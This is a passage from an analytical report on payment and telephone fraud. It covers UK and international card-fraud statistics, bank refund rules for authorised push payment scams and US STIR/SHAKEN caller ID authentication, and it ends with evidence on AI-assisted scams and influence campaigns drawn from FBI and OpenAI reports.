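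Both were probably right to some extent. Remote purchase losses rose 24% in 2004, when the switch to chips was still gathering pace and counterfeit fraud was growing too, so they could grow without displacement. Between 2004 and 2025 they rose by £272.7m, while counterfeit losses fell by £125.0m. Even if all £125.0m had moved online, it would account for less than half of the rise. But displacement could account for more than that, since criminals who moved online may have found more to steal there. For *Strategies of Adaptation and Diversification*, Finch (2011) interviewed fraudsters in 2004 and again in 2009 to find out how they had adapted. She cites the growth of frauds that don't require a PIN as a sign that they had found ways around the new system.

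Stolen-card fraud shows that a defense can also weaken because its owners relax it. Losses fell by 61% in the first six years, then rose most of the way back to their earlier level. King suggests that they rose because more payments now require no PIN. Contactless payments, where the customer taps a card or phone, accounted for £46.8m of fraud in 2025.

Even so, displacement was far from complete. Fraud took about 0.14% of the money spent on British cards in 2004 and 0.057% in 2025.

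### France, Australia and the United States

French figures help separate displacement from the growth of online shopping because they measure fraud as a share of spending. After France adopted the new chip standard in the mid-2000s, remote fraud rose faster than remote purchases, so the growth of online shopping does not fully explain the increase. By 2009, fraud accounted for 0.01% of spending in French shops, 0.26% of remote spending within France and 1.35% of remote spending abroad.

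Remote fraud later fell in France too. Banks gave nearly all cardholders a second way to prove their identity online, and the share of remote spending lost to fraud dropped from 0.364% in 2015 to 0.260% in 2017. The share was about 0.06% for domestic payments that used the extra check.

Australian banks began moving to chip cards in 2008, but the liability shift came only in 2013 and 2014. Remote fraud then increased sharply, which again suggests displacement. Counterfeit fraud also rose, because cash machines didn't have to read chips until the end of 2016, and it fell significantly in 2017. Overall, fraud nearly doubled from 0.038% of card spending in 2010 to 0.075% in 2017. Australia's defenses resembled the partial wall that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, because criminals moved to transactions that chips didn't protect.

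The United States made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Its liability shift took effect in 2015, and by 2022 chips handled nearly 90% of in-person payments with ordinary debit cards. Yet *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud accounted for 0.091% of in-person debit spending in 2021, almost exactly the same as in 2015. One likely reason is that many terminals read the stripe when the chip doesn't work, so a criminal can put a deliberately damaged chip on a copied card. Banks' losses on these payments fell but merchants' losses rose, so the liability shift changed who paid for the fraud without reducing it.

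### Smaller thefts from more people

Whether British card security has improved since 2016 depends on the measure:

| British card fraud | 2016 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | £618.1m | £594.9m | −4% |
| Losses as a share of spending | 0.084% | 0.057% | −32% |
| Cases | 1.8 million | 3.8 million | +107% |
| Average loss per case | £339 | £158 | −54% |

The share of spending lost to fraud is probably the best measure of how safe each pound is. But fraud now affects twice as many cards, and each time someone has to notice it, report it and wait for a new card, even though banks refund the money in almost all cases. Each card counts as one case, so a person with two stolen cards is counted twice. UK Finance says criminals have moved toward more thefts of smaller amounts.

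These figures also help to explain the 70p in every £1 of attempted unauthorized fraud that banks stopped in 2025. For cards alone, they stopped 61p in 2016 and 69p in 2025. Between those years, the value of attempted card fraud rose by 20%, while the losses and fraud rates imply that card spending rose by about 42%. So fraud's share of spending fell partly because banks blocked a larger share of attempts and partly because attempts grew more slowly than spending. The amount blocked is less certain than the amount lost, since there is often no victim to confirm that a blocked payment was fraud.

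### Passcodes obtained by deception

One reason for the smaller thefts is the one-time passcode, a short number that the bank sends to a customer's phone to confirm an online payment. A criminal who has only the card details can't complete the payment. Many criminals now get the code from the customer, for example by posing as the bank's security team and saying they need it to block a fraud. They then make a single purchase or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone.

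UK Finance says this is a common way to get past the codes, but also that the codes have reduced the average loss. The average loss in remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025.

The bank's computer can check that a passcode is correct, but not whether the customer used it. A chip is better protected in this respect, because nobody can talk customers into revealing a secret key they don't know. Because of passcode scams, the figures for unauthorized fraud also include a good deal of manipulation, though UK Finance doesn't say how much.

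### Redirected payments and trusted payees

Authorized fraud relies entirely on manipulating the victim. British losses rose from £420.7m in 2020 to £576.4m in 2025, and cases rose from about 155,000 to 248,000. Losses had already reached £583.2m in 2021 before falling for two years.

UK Finance divides these scams into two groups. In the first, the victim means to pay someone genuine, but a criminal redirects the payment. A couple buying a house might get an email that seems to come from their solicitor, giving new account details for the deposit. In the second group, the money goes exactly where the victim wants it to go, but the trusted payee is a fraud. Losses in millions of pounds were:

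| Group | Scam | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected payment | Posing as the police or a bank | 90.9 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| | False account details on an invoice | 68.8 | 43.1 | 41.3 |
| | Posing as another organization | 55.8 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| | Posing as a company's boss | 4.8 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| | Total | 220.3 | 160.1 | 139.3 |
| Trusted payee | Fake investment | 109.4 | 158.1 | 221.5 |
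| | Goods that never arrive | 51.1 | 98.7 | 118.1 |
| | Fee for a prize, loan or deposit that doesn't exist | 22.2 | 35.3 | 58.4 |
| | Romance | 17.8 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| | Total | 200.5 | 323.9 | 437.2 |

Redirected payments made up more than half of the losses in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. Losses to trusted payees rose 35% in the last year.

Payee-name checks are a plausible part of the explanation. Before a transfer, the bank compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. If the couple enter their solicitor's name and the account belongs to someone else, the bank warns them before they pay someone they didn't intend to. In an investment scam, the victim already has the fraudster's name and expects it to match. Asking whether they know the payee doesn't help much either, because they think they do.

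Name checks can't be the whole explanation, though. The largest banks began introducing them in 2020, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", a transfer that the customer makes.) Yet losses from redirected payments rose to £284m in 2021 before they began to fall. UK Finance also credits public campaigns and warnings during payment. One bank told Frontier Economics that it had added a sign in its app showing whether the bank was really on the phone, along with new rules for spotting suspicious payments. Reports of scammers posing as the bank fell by more than 70%. The bank had no comparison group, and such scams were also falling across the industry, though more slowly.

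Banks have found trusted-payee scams much harder to stop. Romance scams involve 9.7 payments on average and often begin with small ones, so a later transfer may look like part of a normal pattern. Staff sometimes call a customer several times, in some cases for hours, and may still fail to convince them that they are being scammed. Purchase scams are difficult because the average loss is only £671, often in a single payment that looks like ordinary shopping. One payment firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent", because alerts for every small payment would overwhelm its staff and annoy honest customers.

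The 35% rise probably exaggerates how quickly these scams are growing. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, and victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 cases began earlier. Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment and found that authorized fraud over Faster Payments, Britain's main transfer system, was about 21% lower in the year from October 2024 than in 2023. To compare the periods fairly, it included only scams that victims had reported within six months, so its figures can't show whether investment scams rose or fell.

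Timing doesn't explain everything, because losses to the other three kinds of trusted payee also rose by 30% in UK Finance's figures. Frontier Economics also found more purchase and advance-fee scams, but losses to romance scams fell in its data. The two datasets match most closely in showing a decline in redirected payments.

### Making banks pay

Authorized fraud had an incentive problem similar to the one that held back chip terminals. Under a voluntary code, many banks refunded customers who had sent money to a scammer, but the bank that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing. That bank therefore had less reason to look for scammers' accounts.

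Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorized fraud, and the sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and firms may deduct up to £100. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule covers only transfers within the UK, so it wouldn't have helped Mrs Philipp, whose money went to the United Arab Emirates.

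In the first year, victims got back 88% of the losses the rule covered, a total of £173m according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The rate was the same over the first 18 months, according to data from the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026). UK Finance's figure for 2025 is 61% because it includes payments the rule doesn't cover, such as those sent abroad or made by larger businesses. Victims recovered 80% of losses to people posing as the police or a bank, but 48% of losses to fake investments.

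Refunds move the loss from the victim to the banks, while the scammer usually keeps the money. The refund rule can reduce fraud only if it makes firms try harder to prevent it, and there is some evidence that it did. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, and the rule applied to everyone at once, so Frontier Economics couldn't isolate its effect. But several firms said in interviews that the prospect of paying refunds had led them to invest, and one called it "the main driver".

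Some firms worried that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. One argued that nobody would bother to check a stranger selling expensive trainers on Facebook if the bank would cover the loss. There is little sign of this so far. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, although some firms said the standard was hard to apply. In a survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, so it can't yet have changed many people's behavior.

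A more serious concern is that the rule may push scams toward payments it doesn't cover. Consumers' losses from authorized payments to foreign accounts rose from about £21m in 2023 to £60m in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59m to £153m, though they were already growing before the rule. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule saves £73m a year in fraud and costs payment firms £44m to £56m. If the rule caused all the growth in scams abroad, the net benefit could be close to zero, even after allowing for scams that victims hadn't yet reported.

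Cavaglieri reports in *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund* that scammers are also persuading people to approve card payments. A caller may tell the victim that tapping "approve" in the bank's app will cancel a theft, when it sends the money. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,653 complaints about authorized card payments in 2025 across the firms Cavaglieri examined. UK Finance publishes no figures for these scams, so its total for authorized fraud is too low by an unknown amount.

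### Whether platforms should pay too

Banks argue that they are paying for a problem that starts elsewhere. UK Finance reports that 66% of authorized fraud cases in 2025 began online and 17% began through phone calls and texts. Online cases tend to be small, and they accounted for 32% of losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute money, and online marketplaces to verify sellers and keep payments on their own sites. It says banks are the only industry that has to reimburse victims, while other companies profit from fraud on their platforms.

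Banks gain if someone else shares the cost of fraud, but the history of chip cards gives their argument some support. Liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the fraud cheaply. A social media company can check an advertiser before anyone sees an ad for a fake investment, whereas the bank may not hear of it until the customer already trusts the fraudster. In one trial, intelligence from UK Finance helped a large platform detect 30% more fraudulent advertisements.

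It would be harder to divide the cost fairly. Victims report where a scam began, but they may not know, and UK Finance doesn't check their answers. The share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025. A scam may also start with an advertisement on one platform and continue on another company's messaging service before any money moves. If platforms took over part of the cost, banks would have less reason to keep improving their own checks. Frontier Economics reports that some of its interviewees wanted incentives for platforms, but comparing policies was outside its remit. The PSR planned to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

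### Machine-checkable facts and sincere consent

The most successful defenses in this record check a fact that doesn't depend on what the customer believes, such as whether a chip has the right key or whether the name on an account matches the one given. Counterfeit fraud nearly disappeared in Britain once almost every terminal checked the chip, but it survived in the United States, where many terminals could skip the check.

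Such a check protects people only if the fact it verifies is closely connected to the fraud. Cavaglieri describes scammers who tell victims to move money to their own account at a different bank, and then steal it from that account. The payee's name matches because the account is in the victim's name. The refund rule may not apply, since the victim appears to control both accounts.

When a customer sincerely wants to make a payment, the bank has to judge whether they have been deceived, even though they are using their own phone and password and may be acting normally. Still, one large bank told Frontier Economics that it detected 53% of the value of attempted authorized fraud in 2025, up from about 37% in 2021, after investing in better software and spending £3.6 million on staff who talk to customers. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 70p in every £1 for unauthorized fraud,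 because a customer may still insist on paying after the bank detects a scam.

UK Finance's tables don't show which scams used AI, so we can't use them to determine whether AI has already made scams harder to stop. But a more persuasive scammer, though no better at defeating a payment card's chip, could have a large advantage over a bank employee who has to change the victim's mind over the phone.

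## Telephone scams, robocalls and caller ID authentication

A scammer has often phoned a customer before the bank calls about a suspicious payment, so phone companies have an earlier chance to stop the fraud. In the United States, their main technical defense checks whether a caller has the right to use the number displayed.

### Why scam calls are cheap and caller ID is easy to fake

Older telephone lines ran from a building to an exchange, and the phone company knew who paid for each one. International calls were expensive, so a scammer abroad couldn't afford to call everyone. Internet telephony turns calls into data, and software can place thousands at once from almost anywhere. Many of these are robocalls, automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice.

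According to Detroit Free Press figures in WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), American victims of scam calls lost an average of $3,973 in the first half of 2026. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, that would pay for nearly four million calls. Scammers also need someone to talk to the people who respond. This has probably cost them more than the calls, and AI voices could reduce that expense.

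Caller ID is easy to fake because the number is sent as information along with the call, and for decades phone companies generally displayed whatever number they received. Changing the displayed number, known as spoofing, isn't always dishonest. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a doctor who calls from a personal phone but shows the office number, and a domestic violence shelter that hides its own. Phone companies therefore can't block every call that shows a different number from the one it came from without blocking some legitimate calls.

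### How carriers sign calls

The American system is called STIR/SHAKEN, a strained acronym for two sets of technical standards. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, describes how it works. In a typical call:

1. The caller's phone company (the originating carrier) decides how much it can vouch for. It gives the call an A if it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, a B if it knows only the customer, and a C if it can vouch for neither, as with many calls from abroad. These grades are called attestation levels.
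2. It attaches the number, the grade and its own name to the call, along with a digital signature. Only someone with the carrier's secret key can produce this signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
3. Any carriers in between pass the signature along.
4. The receiving carrier uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the number on the way.
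5. Its software combines the grade with other clues, such as a sudden burst of calls from one number, then connects the call, labels it "spam likely" or blocks it.

The secret key used in caller ID authentication belongs to the phone company, unlike the key in a payment card's chip, which identifies the card. The grade a call receives is therefore only as reliable as the company that gives it.

Even a correct A-level attestation shows only that the caller may use the number, not that the caller is honest. A fraudster can register a company, rent a number and call from it without spoofing. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system examines only routing data, so it can't show whether a call is a scam or whether the speaker will be an AI.

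### Lost signatures and undeserved grades

The signature can travel only over internet-based networks, and parts of the American phone system still use older switching equipment. A call that passes through the older equipment loses its signature, even if the carriers at both ends have modern equipment. The receiving carrier then can't tell it from a call that was never signed. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus, a company that sells call-authentication software, says it suspects that some carriers use such routes to hide which calls they signed.

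In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share the company had recorded and up from 38.0% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025*. The data come from hundreds of phone companies that use its software, so they may not represent the whole country. TNS (2026), which sells call-analysis services, puts the signed share at about 85% for traffic between the seven largest carriers but about 20% for the others.

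TransNexus also estimates how many calls at each grade are robocalls:

| Grade on arrival, August 2026 | Share of all calls | Robocalls as a share of these calls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| No listed grade | 52.5% | about 3.5% |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% |

The company doesn't give the fourth row, but it follows from the others if the 3.2% includes unsigned calls, as the wording suggests. On the same assumption, about 43% of robocalls arrived with one of the three grades, compared with 47.5% of all calls, so having a signature is almost no help in identifying robocalls. The grade is more useful, since a call with an A is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall, and one with a C is more than twice as likely.

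Some carriers give A-level attestations too freely. In August, the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. TNS found an A on 17% of confirmed spoofed calls, which should never have one. Carriers earn money from the calls they carry, which gives careless ones a reason not to improve.

The worst traffic may be concentrated enough to block at its source. One company told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analyzed. Payments for goods advertised in spam were similarly concentrated, with three banks handling most of them. But a phone company is easier to replace than a bank if its owners can reopen under another name, so the FCC has proposed that carriers find out who owns the companies whose calls they accept.

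### Rules and enforcement since 1991

American law dealt with unwanted calls long before carriers could sign them:

- **1991:** Congress restricted automated calls and calls with artificial or recorded voices.
- **2003:** The National Do Not Call Registry opened. Telemarketers have to stop calling the numbers on it, but scammers can ignore it.
- **2019:** The TRACED Act led the FCC to require caller ID authentication.
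- **2021:** Large carriers had to start signing calls on their internet-based networks by June 30. Most smaller carriers had until 2022 or 2023.
- **2024:** The FCC ruled in February that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law, which makes most robocalls that use them illegal without the recipient's consent.

The 2024 ruling followed robocalls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged people from voting in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had given them an A-level attestation despite the false caller ID. It later agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

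Many penalties go unpaid. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government collected none of the robocall fines that the FCC imposed in 2023. The FCC can't sue to collect the money, so it refers cases to the Justice Department, which actively pursued only two of the nine it received between January 2018 and November 2023.

Cutting off a carrier is a stronger threat. Phone companies must describe their efforts against robocalls in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company that isn't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies, then more than 1,200 others. Since September 2025, a carrier that hires someone else to sign its calls has had to choose the grades itself and have the calls signed in its own name. Since December 2025, carriers have also had to block calls that appear to come from numbers that never make calls, such as a bank's customer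 service line.

Compliance is still patchy. According to News 12, the consumer group U.S. PIRG found in 2025 that only 4,084 of 9,242 phone companies had fully installed the required technology, and that nearly 3,000 had installed none of it. Many of these companies are small, so the counts are a poor guide to the share of calls they carry.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter standards for giving a call an A-level caller ID attestation, and specific checks on the carriers that pass calls along. It has also proposed a public scorecard of how well phone companies fight illegal robocalls (Revell, 2026, *FCC proposes Robocall Scorecard to rate how well providers protect consumers*). In November it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*).

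### Calls, complaints and losses

The number of robocalls has barely changed since carriers began signing calls. YouMail, a call-blocking company, estimates that Americans received 50 to 55 billion a year over the past five years, including 52.5 billion in 2025 (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). These figures include legal calls, such as pharmacy reminders and school closure notices. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of the 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

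The total number of robocalls can stay flat while the mix of call types changes. Keane (2025) cites U.S. PIRG figures showing that spam robocalls rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in 2025, the highest level in six years. YouMail's count for July 2026 was 2.13 billion. If the two counts use the same categories, spam robocalls have returned to about their 2024 level.

Complaints show a different pattern. The FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), from the Federal Trade Commission, gives the number of complaints in millions:

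| Year to September 30 | All complaints | About robocalls | About live callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 | 3.43 | 1.10 |
| 2022 | 3.05 | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| 2023 | 2.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| 2024 | 2.09 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 2025 | 2.62 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

The first column includes complaints that didn't specify the type of call. Complaints fell sharply in 2022, just after the deadline for big carriers, which fits the idea that signing calls helped. But complaints fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024 while YouMail's total hardly changed, so people probably also became less likely to complain about each call. Someone who doesn't answer may never learn that a call was a scam. Because the rate of complaints per call can change, the rise in 2025 doesn't prove that there were more scam calls.

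Some scammers may have switched from calls to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover. The rules on blocking suspicious texts also don't apply to services such as WhatsApp and iMessage. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023. Comparing a yearly average with one December may exaggerate the growth, and some of it would have happened even without defenses against scam calls.

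Americans reported losing more than $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, and those scams most often began with automated texts. The total covers every means of contact, not just the phone, and leaves out losses that victims didn't report. The average loss of $3,973 per victim of a scam call is a poor guide to the typical loss, because a few people losing their life savings can raise the average a lot.

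The figures don't show whether signing has reduced fraud. The Congressional Research Service reports that people credit signing with a decline of about 11% in illegal spoofed and high-volume robocalls from 2021 to 2022, but adds that its effect on total robocalls is hard to pinpoint. In December 2025 the FCC judged the technology effective at authenticating caller ID when carriers implement it as designed, which is a much narrower claim than that it stops scams.

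### Blocking false domestic numbers at the British border

Britain took a simpler approach. Ofcom, the communications regulator, told phone companies to block calls that arrive from abroad but show a British landline number, with some exceptions for legitimate uses. A carrier knows which connection a call arrived on, so it doesn't need a signature or assurance from another company. Ofcom reported in 2022 that complaints about scam calls had fallen by 65% at TalkTalk, one of the first companies to do this. The drop is large, but it comes from a single company with no comparison group, and complaints are as imperfect a measure in Britain as in America.

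The rule initially left out mobile numbers, because British tourists phoning home from Spain are legitimately calling from abroad with British numbers. Scammers can also get around it by showing a foreign number or renting a real British one. In 2024 Ofcom decided not to introduce a signing system like the American one for the time being.

Like the more successful defenses against payment fraud, the British block checks a fact that neither the scammer nor the victim can change by talking. But it is much narrower than STIR/SHAKEN, because it does not cover false numbers on calls that start within the country.

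### Cloned voices in family emergencies

In a family-emergency scam, a caller poses as a relative who has crashed a car or is in jail and needs money immediately. Before AI, a scammer could sob a few words over a bad line and wait for a worried grandmother to supply a name. Software can now copy a particular person's voice from a short recording, such as a video on social media.

Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, described one of the best-known suspected voice-cloning scams to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. She answered a call from an unknown number and heard a crying voice that she was sure was her 15-year-old daughter's. A man said he had the girl and demanded $1 million, then $50,000. Other parents nearby called the police and DeStefano's husband, who found the girl safe. The main evidence that the voice was cloned is that DeStefano recognized it. Many similar reports also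 rely on recognition, which is weak evidence because frightened people can mistake a stranger's voice for a relative's.

TNS lists voice-cloned impersonations of family members among the scams it tracked in the first half of 2026, but official statistics can't show how common they are. The FTC sorts complaints by topic and by whether the call was a robocall or came from a live caller, but it has no category for cloned voices. Even if it had one, victims may not know whether the voice they heard was cloned.

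Calling back works well against a cloned voice. A grandmother who hangs up and dials her grandson's usual number will reach his phone, because spoofing changes the number on her screen but doesn't redirect her calls. The main technical exception is SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets the phone company to move someone's number to a different phone. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) names SIM swapping as a new threat alongside AI deepfakes.

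A more ordinary problem is that the grandson may not answer. Scammers can explain this in advance by saying he broke his phone or the police took it. A family password helps because it doesn't require reaching anyone else. The family has to choose it in advance, keep it out of their messages and refuse to send money without it. Refusing may be the hardest part, because the caller can say he hit his head and can't remember the password, and a grandmother who believes she is talking to her grandson will want to make an exception.

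Both defenses depend on a frightened person remembering to use them. DeStefano was lucky that people with her could check on her daughter while she was still on the phone. A relative who lives alone could get similar help by agreeing to call a particular friend before sending anyone money.

### Not answering the phone

Many people have adapted by not answering calls from numbers they don't know, which WJR also recommends. This stops even a very persuasive scammer, but it also makes it harder for legitimate callers, such as a clinic using an unfamiliar number, to reach people. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2020, 19% of Americans said they generally answered their cellphone when an unknown number called. Another 67% didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% ignored the voicemail too. According to CBS News, U.S. PIRG says people still don't know whether to trust caller ID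 and may worry about missing an important call.

Voicemail is a reasonable compromise for most calls. It gives the person time to think and to look up the caller's number independently, and it keeps a scammer from responding to doubts. But it delays urgent calls, and a convincing message can still persuade someone to call the scammer back.

Reliable caller ID would make it safer to answer only calls from saved contacts, since a scammer can still reach someone who does this by spoofing one of those contacts' numbers. Although STIR/SHAKEN can't detect whether a caller is lying, it can help by making trusted numbers harder to spoof.

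Caller ID authentication can also hurt honest callers. Receiving carriers are more likely to block a call or label it as spam if it lacks an A-level attestation, so a small clinic may fail to reach patients because its phone company still uses old equipment. In October 2025 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to show a caller's verified name whenever they show customers that a call has an A-level attestation. A patient would then know that the hospital was calling. But a fraudster with a properly registered company could also get a verified name, and people might trust it more than an unknown number.

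## AI-assisted scams and influence campaigns in use

Experiments measure AI persuaders' effects on people who have agreed to take part. Evidence of how scammers and propagandists have used AI comes mostly from victims' complaints and from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. Victims often don't know whether AI was involved. The companies can see how someone used their models, but usually not whether the scam or campaign worked.

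### How the FBI counts AI-related fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025 and classed 22,364 of them (2.2%) as AI-related, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Those complaints involved losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. This misses victims who never learned that a language model wrote the messages. It may also include scams with no AI persuader, such as one that promised profits from an "AI trading" program. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how far AI may be involved, and points out that AI-related complaints account for only $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment losses. But that share would also be small if most of the scammers hadn't used AI. AI-assisted scams make up about 4% of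 all complaints if half of their victims mention AI, and 44% if one in twenty does.

These averages, worked out from the FBI's totals, compare complaints that mention AI with all complaints of the same type:

| Type of complaint | Share that mention AI | Average loss if AI is mentioned | Average loss in all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
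| Romance and family emergency | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech support | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| All types | 2.2% | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The loss per complaint in the last row is nearly twice as high for AI-related complaints, mostly because more of them involve investment scams, which are very expensive for victims. These scams make up 19% of the AI-related complaints and 7% of the total, which explains about two thirds of the gap. AI-related losses are higher for some types of scam and lower for others. The high figure for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, is based on just 135 complaints.

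The FBI didn't use the AI label in its 2023 and 2024 figures, so its data can't show a trend in AI-related losses. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all the AI-related losses, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise. British bank figures don't count AI-assisted scams separately.

Many victims never complain to anyone. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family.

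### AI inside two scam operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write social media ads for a fake dating service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose a type of woman and relationship, then sent him to the messaging service Telegram, where human workers using ChatGPT and automated software continued the conversation. A "mentor" pressed the victim to pay for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a large fee, which they called the "kill".

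The scammers also used ChatGPT for much of their office work. They used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to produce daily reports that listed how much they hoped to take from each victim. Their messages to ChatGPT suggest they may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this.

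The division of labor partly resembles the one insiders described to Gressel and colleagues, in which experienced people handled the final stage. Here a chatbot did the first screening and people took over as the payments grew, although they also had ChatGPT write their messages. One worker could therefore manage more victims and write to them in a language they didn't share.

Another Cambodian operation targeted people who had already been scammed. It posed as law firms that could recover their money, and most often used ChatGPT to translate messages with victims. It also produced fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements that discouraged victims from getting a second opinion. One of its websites imitated the FBI's complaint center, so a victim who tried to report a fraud could end up talking to the scammers.

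OpenAI thinks a scam's success depends in large part on how it reaches people, however much AI it uses. The dating scam needed paid ads, Telegram accounts, and bank transfers or digital wallets. The companies that provide these can refuse service even if the scam's messages are flawless.

### The reach of AI-assisted influence campaigns

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate how far covert influence campaigns have spread, from 1 to 6. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and finds no wider audience. A Category 3 campaign has reached several communities on several platforms, and a Category 4 campaign has also been picked up by mainstream media. None of the five campaigns described in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) scored above 2 in May 2024.

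Some campaigns disclosed in 2026 scored higher:

| Campaign | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Comments and cartoons about US policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views per post, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
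| "Fish Food" | Russia | Batches of social media posts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone" | Several countries | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Few reactions on Facebook, some articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
| "No Bell" | Russia | Articles about African politics | Up to 3,000 followers per page, articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
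| "Dark Clark" | Russia | Internal reports | False claims that drew fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describe the first two, and the next three are in the same report as the Cambodian scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that Dark Clark was the first Category 5 campaign OpenAI had disrupted.

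The campaigns in Categories 4 and 5 reached those levels by placing stories in news outlets or circulating forgeries, which propagandists did long before AI, so the rise from 2 to 5 should not be read as a measure of AI's growing persuasiveness. In Dark Clark, Russian operatives controlled a research center in Latin America through an invented person. Its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, and wrote much of its research themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). ChatGPT did help with fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

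Fish Food was close to an experiment on what AI-written text can achieve by itself. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most-viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The first account had about 700 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. Follower counts may therefore not fully explain the difference, but it is hard to attribute to the writing. This supports Mercier's argument that finding an audience is harder than producing the message. View counts also don't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

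A Chinese campaign shows that a large effort can achieve little. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found matching videos with no more than four views each, and tweets that typically had no engagement. According to the user, the platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

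The same user's reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics, many meant to silence people. In one case, the operators claimed they had provoked a Chinese dissident into arguing on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. When OpenAI checked, X had restricted his account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm why. If the claim is true, the operators used a defense against abuse to silence him, an effect that view counts would not measure.

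### Whether the successful campaigns stay hidden

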